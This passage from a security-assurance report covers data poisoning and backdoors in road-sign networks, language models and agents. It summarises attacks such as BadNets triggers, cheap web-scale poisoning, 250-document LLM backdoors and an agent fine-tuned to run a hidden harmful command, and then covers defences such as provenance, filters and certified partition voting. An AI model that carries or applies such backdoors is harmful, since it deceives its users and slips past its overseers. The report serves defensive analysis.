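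Labels pass through this state together with the photographs. Pre-trained weights do so when developers fine-tune them, and so do checkpoints when training resumes. Weights in memory normally do not, because developers freeze them before release. An exception is continual learning, which *Machine learning principles*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines as adjusting or training a model after deployment based on its use. The pictures a car takes on the road then become training data too. Bitton and colleagues add that production systems retrain often on fresh data and automate the steps, so new material may shape the weights before anyone has looked at it.

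### Where the threat catalogues put poisoning and tampering

Engineers can use catalogues of known attacks to look for threats to a learned component, much as they use STRIDE for other components. The catalogues classify corrupting training data as poisoning, but they differ in how they treat altered weights.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive systems, such as a road-sign classifier, partly by the stage at which they happen. At the training stage, they distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters. They say model poisoning occurs mostly in federated learning, where many participants send updates to a shared model, and in supply chains, where a supplier may add malicious code to a model. The deployment-stage attacks they list work through inputs and queries. The scheme therefore has no obvious place for an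 intruder who replaces the weight file on an update server, and they leave attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity.

NCSC defines poisoning more narrowly, as introducing malicious data into training to make the model fail on a particular input, degrade it in general or plant a backdoor. The other attacks it lists are evasion, which covers adversarial examples, and privacy attacks. NCSC does not list weight tampering, although its document has separate principles on securing the supply chain and the development infrastructure.

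MITRE's public database ATLAS is organized by the stages of an attack. Like ATT&CK, MITRE's database of conventional attacks, it lists tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage (reconnaissance, for example), and the techniques used to achieve them. Poisoning training data and manipulating a model are listed as separate techniques. ATLAS is useful for writing attack paths, which are sequences of such steps, but less useful for checking whether the list of assets is complete.

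Kawamoto and colleagues define model poisoning broadly to include attacks on pre-trained models, training code and settings, and the trained model itself. But they leave out fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs hardware to cause errors, because they class it as a conventional threat to which engineers can apply conventional controls. They also observe that the main conventional security standards have not dealt with threats specific to machine learning. An assurance case could easily overlook weights in memory if the machine-learning team leaves them to the hardware team, whose own threat catalogue doesn't mention that a small change to the weights could make a car misread a sign.

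None of these catalogues is sufficient evidence for a claim of completeness. Vassilev and colleagues state that their terms and classes are not exhaustive, and NCSC says that its principles are neither a checklist nor a comprehensive assurance framework. Foundjem and colleagues collected 93 threats, 26 from ATLAS, 12 from a public database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers. They report several that ATLAS lacked, including the theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces. They used a language model for much of the extraction, so the exact counts may be inaccurate.

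### Threat analyses of driving systems

A catalogue only names the threats. Two recent analyses of self-driving cars show how far researchers have got in working out an attack path and a countermeasure for poisoning.

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) combined the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434 with a safety analysis and applied both to a network that interprets camera images. In one of their nine threat scenarios, an attacker uploads manipulated images to the training data. This is the only scenario whose feasibility they rate as high, with the comment "easy injection", and they also rate its risk as high. They list "dataset integrity monitoring" as the countermeasure and describe no attack path. If the monitoring checks only for changes made after collection, it would miss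 this attack, because the images are manipulated before they are uploaded.

The researchers' choice of assets makes an attack path harder to write. They identified six assets but set three aside because the limitations of neural networks do not directly affect them. Those three include the pipeline for training and updating the model, through which the poisoned images would have to pass. The researchers acknowledge that their ratings rest on their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. They mention two earlier studies of driving systems. Ghosh and colleagues included attacks on traffic signs, while Grosse and Alahi rated AI attacks but did not carry out a full threat analysis.

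*Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) lists 42 threats to a whole vehicle and scores each from five ratings, such as the damage it could do and how easily an attacker could repeat it. Poisoning of the decision-making model scores 3.8, the highest score, which it shares with five other threats. The paper gives one line of advice against it, "Secure training pipelines, validate input data." "Machine learning tampering" has the lowest score, 2.4, but the entry describes an attack that uses machine learning to alter data, so it is little help with altered weights. The scores are also inconsistent, since overloading a laser sensor has the same five ratings as this entry but scores 2.5.

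None of the seven data stores in their model holds a training set, and none is specifically for weights. One holds software updates, for which they recommend authentication and signature checks. If the weights are delivered in an update, those measures would help against an intruder who replaces the file on its way to the car, but not against data poisoning.

Both analyses treat poisoning as one of the most serious threats but give it a one-line answer. The attack path for the lamp request included an entry point, a unit that the intruder took over and a final effect. A similar path for poisoning would have to state whose images the developer accepts, why the labellers and data checks let the false ones through, and how their effect survives training. For a backdoor, the path would also have to include the point, perhaps years later, when somebody shows the trigger to a car on the road.

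Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, an existing tool for this work, so that its paths can combine ordinary intrusions with attacks on a machine-learning pipeline. Such a path might run from a stolen password to the training data and on to the model's decisions. They built the extension for company computer networks, so engineers who wanted to use it for a driving function would first have to add the camera cars, the labelling contractor and the vehicle to its description of the system.

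## How little poisoned data is enough, and what does that do to claims about a dataset?

The developers of a road-sign network can rarely promise that every training photograph is genuine, but they might hope to promise that almost all are. Whether that promise is useful in a security case depends on how many poisoned items an attacker needs. Researchers study this by poisoning their own training sets, training networks on them and counting how often the planted behaviour appears. Their answers range from a handful of items to a tenth of a dataset or more, depending on which behaviour the attacker wants and what else the attacker controls.

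### Traffic signs and web images

The yellow square that disguises a stop sign comes from an experiment in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used 8,612 images of American traffic signs to train a network to tell stop signs, speed limits and warning signs apart. The researchers backdoored three such networks by adding copies of stop-sign images that were labelled "speed limit" and carried a small trigger picture, either a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. On ordinary images, a network trained on clean data was right 90.0% of the time on average, and the backdoored networks scored 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%. But the backdoored networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with the trigger as speed limits. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and a backdoored network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

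Gu and colleagues acted as a contractor paid to train a customer's network, so they could change the training settings as well as the data. In a test on handwritten digits, they report that the attack works even when only 10% of the training images are backdoored. That is still a lot of poisoned data, and a stranger who posts photographs on public websites could hardly supply a tenth of a large dataset.

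They then retrained the last layers of the poisoned American-sign network on clean images of Swedish signs, as a developer might do with downloaded weights. The resulting network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. A Swedish network built the same way from an unpoisoned American network scored 72.7% on ordinary signs and 70.2% on those with the trigger. Part of the planted behaviour therefore survived the retraining, as a loss of accuracy on signs with the trigger.

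Six years later, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated the cost for an outsider to get bad images into datasets of hundreds of millions of items. Many such datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures afresh, so whoever controls an address at that moment decides which picture arrives. The researchers used the prices of addresses whose registration had lapsed to estimate that $60 could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million images.

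Carlini and colleagues also simulated an attack on their own computers by training a model that matches images to text. They replaced 1,000 of its training images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, choosing images from web addresses that would have cost up to $1,000 in total. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the model misclassify one particular picture. This is a much weaker attack than a trigger that works on any stop sign, because it affects only a single picture. They did not poison any public dataset, and when they searched two of the datasets for signs of such an attack, they found none.

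Engineers can use these prices, along with their own judgement, to rate how feasible it is to plant manipulated images. An attack that costs $60 and needs little skill supports a high feasibility rating for any developer who trains on pictures from such a list. It is less relevant to a developer whose own camera cars take all the photographs.

### A number or a percentage?

Researchers have often reported the poisoned share of a dataset. If an attack's success depends on that share, larger datasets are harder to poison because the attacker needs more documents. Poisoning 0.1% of a dataset takes a thousand documents if the dataset has a million, and a million if it has a billion. Researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*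 (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They increased the training text in proportion to model size, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Into each training set they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable; a rise of 50 means visibly damaged text. With 100 documents the attack failed, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The attack worked about as well on the largest model, where 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, as on the smallest, where they made up 0.0035%.

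Souly and colleagues got similar results with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also poisoned fine-tuning data so that a model that normally refuses harmful requests would comply when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and the researchers leave open whether subtler ones need more examples. It is also uncertain how long the backdoors last. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. In another experiment, the pretraining backdoors did not survive the later fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. That experiment used relatively small models and a simple form of fine-tuning, though, and the researchers cite earlier work by Hubinger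 and colleagues in which backdoors persisted through such training, particularly in larger models. A security case therefore could not rely on later training to remove a backdoor, but the study does not show that 250 documents would compromise a finished commercial product.

Poisoning can also do harm without a trigger. In January 2025, a team led by the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann published a study of medical language models in *Nature Medicine*. According to NYU Langone, Oermann's hospital, the team simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, and found that replacing as little as 0.001% of the data with medical misinformation significantly increased the risk of harmful output. The result is expressed as a share of the data, so it doesn't help decide whether the count or the share matters. It shows that a dataset can be 99.999% free of deliberate falsehoods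 and still produce a worse medical model.

A more complicated behaviour may need more poisoned data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent (a language model that can run commands on a computer) to run an extra harmful command under a certain condition. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and installation became common from about 1,000. A set of 750 failed even when it made up almost half of the data. The outcome depended on the count, as it had for Souly and colleagues, but the threshold was several times higher. The evidence is narrower, though, because the number of clean examples varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181.

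Near the threshold, the backdoor's success depended partly on chance. Pallakonda and colleagues repeated one combination four times with different random starting values, and the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The training error was almost the same in all four runs, so it did not indicate how well the backdoor worked. Finding no backdoor after one training run is therefore weak evidence that the next run on the same data will be clean.

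A press report gives a far smaller number. According to Digital Trends, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, needed only ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make an openly available model write insecure code reliably. This behaviour differs from the one in *SilentCall*, and it is hard to say why ten examples were enough without knowing which model she used and how much clean data there was.

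### Perception and control networks

A road-sign network usually learns from far fewer examples than a language model, and it is uncertain whether a fixed number of poisoned examples would be enough to compromise it too. Testing this would require keeping that number fixed while making the dataset many times larger. Vision researchers more often vary the poisoned share of a dataset of one size, which cannot show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share.

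Experiments on models that match images to text offer some support for the view that a fixed number of poisoned samples is enough. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) reports that attack success on two image collections, *CC3M* and *YFCC*, rises rapidly with the number of poisoned samples and then levels off. On *YFCC*, attacks aimed at a single image stopped improving at 35 poisoned samples per target. The researchers consider this consistent with the view that the quantity of poisoned samples drives the attack's success.

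Studies of detectors and driving models report the amount of poisoned data as a percentage. *CIS-BA* (2025) used a person holding an umbrella overhead as a trigger for a common object detector, and the attack's success levelled off once more than 0.9% of the training samples were poisoned. *BadDreamer* (2026) tested rates of 2.5% and 5% on a model that predicts what a car's camera will see next. The trigger was a particular rider on the road, and in 86.2% of end-to-end tests it made the system plan as if the road were clear.

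Other attacks on vision models failed. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), none of three backdoors worked in a model that answers questions about pictures when only 0.1% of the examples were poisoned. *BadDet+* (2026), which studies object detectors, concludes that data poisoning alone is insufficient, because existing attacks still failed in some cases even when the poisoned share was increased substantially.

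It would be risky to conclude from such failures that small amounts of poison are harmless, because attacks improve. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked models that control a robot arm. They poisoned five of 500 demonstrations, and in one set of simulated tasks their backdoor made the robot complete the attacker's task in 86.4% of trials. Two earlier methods, with the same 1% of poisoned data, succeeded in 7.6% and 14.8%. Without the trigger, the robot still completed 95.2% of its ordinary tasks. *State Backdoor* (2026) needed to poison 10% of the data to exceed 90% success on another robot model.

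Like Gu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues controlled the training procedure. Their five demonstrations are therefore relevant to a developer who downloads a finished robot model and finds that the accompanying dataset looks 99% clean. They do not show what a stranger could do to a developer who trains the network in-house.

### What "99.99% vetted" is worth

Suppose a company has 100 million training items and claims that it has vetted 99.99% of them. That leaves 10,000 unvetted items, and 250 poisoned ones would make up just 2.5% of those. To leave fewer than 250 items unvetted, the company would have to vet more than 99.99975% of the dataset. If the dataset grows tenfold and the vetted percentage stays the same, the number of unvetted items also grows tenfold.

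The claim would be stronger if the unvetted items were random. If the vetting caught every bad item it checked and skipped one item in 10,000 at random, an attacker who submitted 250 items would on average get 0.025 of them through. But the unvetted items may well have something in common, such as coming from one contractor or arriving in the last week before training, and an attacker who knows this can send all the poisoned items that way. The case therefore has to state which items the company did not vet and who could have supplied them.

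Companies with very large datasets may inspect only a random sample. Let *N* be the number of items, *k* the number of poisoned ones and *n* the number a reviewer inspects. Assume that she recognises every poisoned item she sees. Her chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−*kn*/*N*)

If 250 of 100 million items are poisoned, inspecting 10,000 gives *kn*/*N* = 0.025, or about a 2.5% chance of finding at least one poisoned item. A 95% chance requires *kn*/*N* to be about 3, which means inspecting about 1.2 million items. At ten seconds per item, that takes about 3,300 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person.

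| Items in the dataset | Poisoned items | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 225 |
| 100,000 | 250 | about 1,200 |
| 100,000 | 10 | about 26,000 |
| 100 million | 250 | about 1.2 million |
| 100 million | 10 | about 26 million |

A larger dataset takes proportionally more work to review but no more work to poison. Inspection is therefore much more practical for small datasets. For example, a robotics team with 500 demonstrations can watch them all.

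If a reviewer inspects 10,000 items and finds nothing wrong, she can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.03% of the items are poisoned. In a dataset of 100 million, that allows up to 30,000 poisoned items, 120 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. If she found one of those 250, she would know that an attack took place, but she would still have to find the other 249.

### Poisoned items that look harmless

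The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every poisoned item. If she recognises only half of them, she needs about 2.4 million inspections, and if she recognises none, no amount of inspection helps. Clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned items are correctly labelled, are harder to spot than a mislabelled stop sign. *Mirage* (2026) describes one against detectors that use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The attack aims to make the detector mistake pedestrians and cyclists for cars. A reviewer who only compared labels with scenes would pass every poisoned item.

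The effect of an example can also depend on the rest of the dataset. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found sets of poisoned examples that failed to install a backdoor on their own but did so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. They found this in language models and in an image classifier. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave the cause of the odd behaviour ambiguous, and the clean examples show the network that the trigger causes it. Suppose every picture in a small poisoned set shows a yellow square and has the label "speed limit". A network trained only on that set could learn to answer "speed limit" every time. If the training data also includes correctly labelled stop signs without the square, the yellow square distinguishes the two groups.

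This is a problem for a common way of testing data, in which an engineer trains a small network on a suspicious batch and approves the batch if no backdoor appears. A network trained on the full dataset could still have a backdoor.

The images a reviewer inspects may also differ from those the network is trained on. In the datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied, an image could change after the curators looked at it and before a developer downloaded it. A vetting record therefore needs to identify the exact files used in training.

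An author could try to replace "almost all the data is clean" with a numerical limit, such as "no outsider could have supplied more than *k* of the training items". Provenance records might support that claim. The author would also need a reason to believe that *k* items are too few to do harm, and the experiments supply no general value for *k*. A hundred poisoned documents failed to make language models produce gibberish, but 35 samples per target were enough for *ToxicTextCLIP*'s attack on single images to reach its full effect. A poisoning certificate, where available, could supply a value for *k* that does not depend on which attacks researchers have tried.

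### Why a good test score does not rule out a backdoor

Developers usually test a network on images not used in training. Let *q* be the share of test images that contain the attacker's trigger. If a backdoored network and a clean one give the same outputs on all images without the trigger, their scores can differ by at most *q*. The developers don't know the trigger, so *q* is normally zero and the scores are identical. If the trigger were a yellow square and one test image in 10,000 happened to contain it, the scores would differ by at most 0.01 percentage points.

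Real backdoors often cause small changes on ordinary inputs too, but these are easy to miss. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), simple classifiers learned backdoors that worked 96.7% to 100% of the time. On a standard set of handwritten digits, their accuracy on clean images changed by no more than 1.15 percentage points. Souly and colleagues found no significant difference between a backdoored language model and the clean version on standard benchmarks. Across 18 benchmarks, the average scores of Pallakonda and colleagues' larger poisoned models stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the original model's.

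Average accuracy can also hide evidence of poisoning. In the traffic-sign experiment, the network with the bomb trigger lost only 2.9 points of average accuracy, but its accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Reporting accuracy for each kind of sign would have shown this fall, though a tester might have blamed it on poor training data. The network with the flower trigger lost 3.6 points on speed-limit signs and scored slightly higher than the clean network overall.

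Adding more test images does little to solve the problem because there are too many possible triggers. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels, each either black or white, can form 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰, and a trigger can also be part of the scene, such as a person with an umbrella. Testers may still find a backdoor by chance, because some backdoors respond to things that resemble the trigger. The backdoor in *BadDreamer* also worked in 24.6% of tests with a rider in blue clothes and 31.4% with a yellow bicycle. A test set with many unusual riders might have exposed it.

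Ordinary tests can also catch an attacker who uses too many poisoned examples. In the *SilentCall* experiments, backdoored agents often ran the harmful command without the trigger when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. Only 7 of 27 such agents did so on 2% or fewer of ordinary requests, compared with 31 of 36 when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones.

Poisoning without a trigger should be easier to detect, since any suitable question can bring out the bad behaviour, but the test still has to include such a question. NYU Langone reports that the most popular open benchmarks failed to identify the poisoned medical models. A program that checked the models' answers against a database of medical relationships caught 91.9% of the malicious content in a simulation.

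In a security case, a test report can support the claim that the network classifies signs correctly under conditions like those in the test set. The claim that the network contains no backdoor needs its own branch, with evidence about the data, the training process or the finished weights. If an author attaches the test report to that branch, a reviewer can raise the defeater that the backdoored traffic-sign networks would have passed the same test.

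## Can the training process limit what poisoned data can do?

The training process is one possible source of evidence that a network has no backdoor. Developers can record where each training item came from, remove items that look suspicious, and train in a way that limits how much a few bad items can change the network. If they buy a network instead of training it, they can ask the supplier to prove how it produced the weights.

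### Records of who supplied the data

Provenance is a verifiable record of where data or a model came from and what happened to it afterwards. Such records usually rely on a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from a file. Changing a single pixel of a photograph changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If a supplier signs a list of hashes with a secret key, developers can detect any picture that somebody swaps later. They could also use hashes to check whether a picture in the web-address datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied had changed since the curators looked at it.

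A bill of materials lists the parts of a product, and some developers now write them for trained models. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes entries that identify the training, validation and test data, record their history and link them to the model with hashes, without including the data itself. These records help most after an incident. If a contractor turns out to be dishonest, for example, the developers can look up which networks were trained on his pictures, even after several rounds of retraining.

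A record of training written afterwards may be mistaken or falsified. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a prototype platform that runs the training itself and signs the bill of materials as it does so. Users cannot run their own code, because it could falsify the record, and the platform so far supports only a few approved kinds of training. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends entering hashes of the training data in an append-only log before training starts, so that nobody can change the record later. *Atlas* (2025) builds on in-toto, a framework that lets developers verify that only the expected parties performed each step in a supply chain and that the steps happened in the right order.

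*Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that a bill of materials describes what a product contains but not the process behind it, such as whether a person reviewed a change. Access logs fill part of this gap by recording which account changed a file and when, although an intruder using an employee's stolen password will appear as that employee.

Labelling contractors need separate controls. A company can mix in pictures whose correct labels it already knows and see how the contractor labels them. That catches careless work, but a labeller who mislabels only stop signs with a yellow square will pass unless the check pictures include such a sign. Sending every picture to two contractors who cannot see each other's answers is safer, since both would have to give the same false label. This doubles the cost of labelling and does nothing against clean-label poisoning.

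*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) treats signed records as strong evidence of a product's identity, integrity and origin, but not as proof that the system is safe. In a security case, they can support the claim that the named suppliers delivered these files and nobody has changed them since, but not that the suppliers were honest or that the scenes they photographed were free of tampering. If somebody sticks yellow squares on a town's speed-limit signs, the camera car's pictures of those signs will still have valid signed records. The records can, however, support a count, such as "untrusted suppliers provided at most 20 of these pictures".

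### Filters, and attackers who know about them

Filtering means searching the training data for suspicious examples and removing them. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes filters that run each example through a network and discard those that produce unusual internal values. Other filters track each example's error during training. A network often learns poisoned examples faster than clean ones, so a very low error early in training suggests poisoning. But *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) notes that some clean examples reach errors as low as the poisoned ones, so no fixed threshold separates the two groups exactly.

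Developers therefore have to decide how much data to discard. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) ranked the examples in a poisoned image collection by how much they stood out, removed the most suspicious and retrained the model on the rest. Removing 10% had little effect on ordinary performance, and when the trigger was a small patch, removing 1% stopped the attack. The researchers could check this by testing whether the backdoor still worked, which a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't do. In a dataset of 100 million items, removing 1% means discarding a million items to get rid of perhaps 250 poisoned ones. Filters can also depend on other evidence. The one in *SCR* (2026) requires a small set of labelled examples that the developers already know to be clean.

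An attacker who knows the filter can try to design examples that pass it. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes this as the central difficulty, because an attacker can suppress the feature of poisoned examples that a filter relies on and keep the harmful effect. It cites attacks from 2020 and 2023 that did so.

Some filters have done well against informed attackers. *GradSentry* (2026) filters the data used to fine-tune language models. It computes each example's gradient, which is the change the example would make to the weights, and flags those whose gradients spread evenly over many directions. In one test, the attackers knew how the filter worked, how it set its threshold and which weights it examined, and they shaped their examples to resemble complicated clean ones. The filter still caught every poisoned example on three question-answering datasets. Without it, the backdoor worked in 66% to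 almost 100% of attempts. On one dataset, though, the published scores imply that about 43% of the examples it removed were clean. The filter's designers also devised the attack, and someone else might devise a better one.

Even a high catch rate doesn't limit the harm by itself. If a filter catches 90% of poisoned items and the attacker needs 250 to get through, the attacker can submit 2,500. A filter report supports the claim that the developers removed the kinds of examples that certain named attacks produce. An assurance case claiming that the remaining data is clean would also need a reason to believe that no other attack matters, and experiments alone can't provide one.

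### Deep Partition Aggregation

A poisoning certificate is a proof that a prediction would not change if an attacker altered up to a stated number of training examples. It applies to every possible attack of that size, including ones nobody has thought of. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced a method (DPA for short) that many later certificates build on. It has three steps:

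1. **Split the data.** A program calculates a number from each training example and uses it to assign the example to one of *k* parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by *k* and take the remainder. The result depends only on the example itself, so adding or removing other examples can't move it to a different part.
2. **Train one model on each part.** The same part must always produce the same model, so they sort the examples before training and fix the random starting values.
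3. **Take a vote.** All *k* models classify the input, and the class with the most votes wins. If there is a tie, the class that comes first in a fixed list wins.

Suppose an attacker inserts one poisoned example. It goes into one part, so it can affect only one model. The proof makes the pessimistic assumption that this single example gives the attacker complete control of that model's vote. At worst the model switches from the winning class *c* to a rival class *c*′, so that *c* loses a vote and *c*′ gains one. The gap between them shrinks by two. If *n*(*c*) is the number of votes for *c*, the gap after *r* insertions or deletions is at least

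*n*(*c*) − *n*(*c*′) − 2*r*

The prediction stays the same as long as this is above zero, or equal to zero when a tie favours *c*. The number of insertions and deletions that the vote can tolerate is therefore half the gap, rounded down, with an adjustment for ties:

*r* = ⌊(*n*(*c*) − *n*(*c*′) − *t*) / 2⌋

Here *t* is 1 if a tie would favour the rival and 0 otherwise. When there are several rivals, the smallest result applies.

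For example, suppose 1,000 models classify a sign, and 700 vote for "stop" and 300 for "speed limit". If an attacker switches 200 votes from "stop" to "speed limit", the result is a tie. The prediction therefore tolerates 200 inserted or deleted examples if ties favour "stop", and 199 if they favour "speed limit". Altering an existing picture counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the altered picture may land in a different part, so the same vote tolerates 100 altered pictures, or 99 if ties favour "speed limit".

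The developers can use this result even if their dataset already contains poison. If it differs from a clean dataset by no more than *r* examples, models trained on the clean one would have given the same answer. That answer could still be wrong, because a certificate shows only that the poison didn't change it.

### What the certificates cost

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on three standard image collections: MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes) and a German traffic-sign collection (39,209 pictures of 43 kinds of sign). In the table, the tolerance is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified. The training times, calculated from the published time per part, are for one graphics processor training the models one after another.

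| Dataset | Parts | Tolerance | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | none | 44.52% | 23.20% | 5 hours |
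| German traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% | 2.2 hours |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.90% | 35.64% | 2.7 hours |

The tolerance can never exceed half the number of parts, so a strong certificate needs many parts. But more parts mean fewer examples for each model. With 50 parts, each traffic-sign model learns from about 784 pictures, or 18 per kind of sign. With 100 parts, it has only nine per kind of sign, and the accuracy of the vote falls from 89.20% to 55.90%. MNIST can be split much further because a model can learn its digits from a few dozen examples.

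A road-sign reader that is wrong 11% of the time is hardly fit for a car, and this one tolerates only 20 poisoned pictures, or 0.05% of the training set. Training is practical for datasets of this size, since developers can train the networks in parallel. Running the system is more demanding, because the car has to store 50 networks and run all of them on every sign. For large language models, the method looks impractical. To tolerate the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, a company would need at least 500 models, each trained on one five-hundredth of the text.

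The results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels, as might happen when a company takes all its own photographs and sends them to a contractor for labelling. Every model can then learn general visual features from all the photographs, and only the labels have to be divided among the models. With 400 parts, this version of DPA reached 95.80% accuracy on the German signs and tolerated 176 false labels. With 1,000 parts, it reached 89.02% on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392. The security case then has to show that the photographs are trustworthy, which would not be true in the example of the town with the yellow squares.

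### Checking one input at a time

A certificate applies to one input. The tolerance of 20 in the table is a median over the test images, so an engineer can't use it to judge how secure the reading of a particular stop sign is. But the car can calculate a certificate for each sign as it drives, because the calculation requires only the models' vote counts.

This lets engineers use the certificate and the provenance records together. Suppose that, according to the records, untrusted suppliers inserted at most ten of the training pictures. The engineers could program the car to act on a reading only if the vote tolerates ten insertions, and otherwise to slow down and alert the driver. They could then claim in the assurance case that those pictures cannot make the car act on a reading that clean training data would not have produced. However, the car may reject many correct readings, because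 with 50 models the winning reading needs a lead of at least 20 votes, which may be rare in fog.

Developers might also split the training data by supplier instead of by picture. DPA works with any fixed rule that assigns an example to a part using only the example itself, so the rule could use the name of the supplier who signed it. A dishonest supplier who couldn't sign under several names would then control at most one vote, however many pictures he sent. Each model would train only on pictures from the suppliers assigned to its part, which might all come from a single region. Levine and Feizi split their data by pixel values, so their results don't show how accurate such a system would be.

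The vote also offers protection against backdoors. When a car's camera captures a stop sign with a yellow square on it, the certificate covers that exact image, including the square. If the tolerance is high enough, models trained on clean data would have classified the image the same way. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the underlying assumption that the trigger doesn't work without poisoned training data. The vote will still misclassify a sign if the sticker on it also fools networks trained on clean data.

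### Newer certificates

Engineers may want to certify before release how a system would respond to triggers, when they can't yet see the images an attacker will use. The certificate then has to cover changes to the input as well as to the training data. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) trained thousands of models, each on a random sample of the data with random noise added to the images. The sampling leaves out most of the poisoned examples, and the noise masks small changes to the rest. On the simple task of telling a handwritten 1 from a 7, certified accuracy stayed above 45% with 2% of the training set poisoned. An earlier method that added noise to the whole dataset could certify nothing useful beyond 0.5%.

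The guarantee is statistical, and it required 10,000 models for the digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. It also covers only very small triggers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as usual, the largest change covered in the digit experiments is equivalent to turning one pixel from black to white, so a yellow square would be far too large. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines DPA with input noise. It also derives certificates from differentially private training, which limits each example's effect on the weights and adds noise to mask the remaining effect.

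Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) tried to certify ordinary training, without a vote, in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. At every update, they calculate the lowest and highest value that each weight could reach if an attacker had poisoned the data. After training, they check whether any weights within those ranges could change the prediction. This typically takes less than twice as long as normal training and produces a single network. But the ranges widen with every update, and the results are weak when there are many classes. The limit on poisoned examples also applies to each batch (the group of examples behind one update), so an attacker who poisons a few examples in every batch may poison many in total. Sosnin and colleagues found no setting on MNIST in which their method beat DPA.

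Fine-tuning only the last layers of existing networks gave more useful results. One network learned to recognise an additional eye disease from retinal scans, with 3,000 scans of the disease in each batch. An attacker would have had to mislabel about 600 of them before the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the original network. For another fine-tuned network, which predicts a car's steering angle, the bounds on how far false labels could shift its predictions got worse as more false labels were allowed.

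Recent work on false labels suggests that DPA is too pessimistic in assuming that a single bad example can change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many false labels it would take to change each model's vote. On CIFAR-10, one of their systems tolerated a median of 219 false labels when they split the training data into 10 parts, compared with 173 when they split it into 1,000. A single model trained on all the data had some certified predictions at up to 1,000 false labels, or 2% of the training set. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, which real networks approach as their layers get wider.

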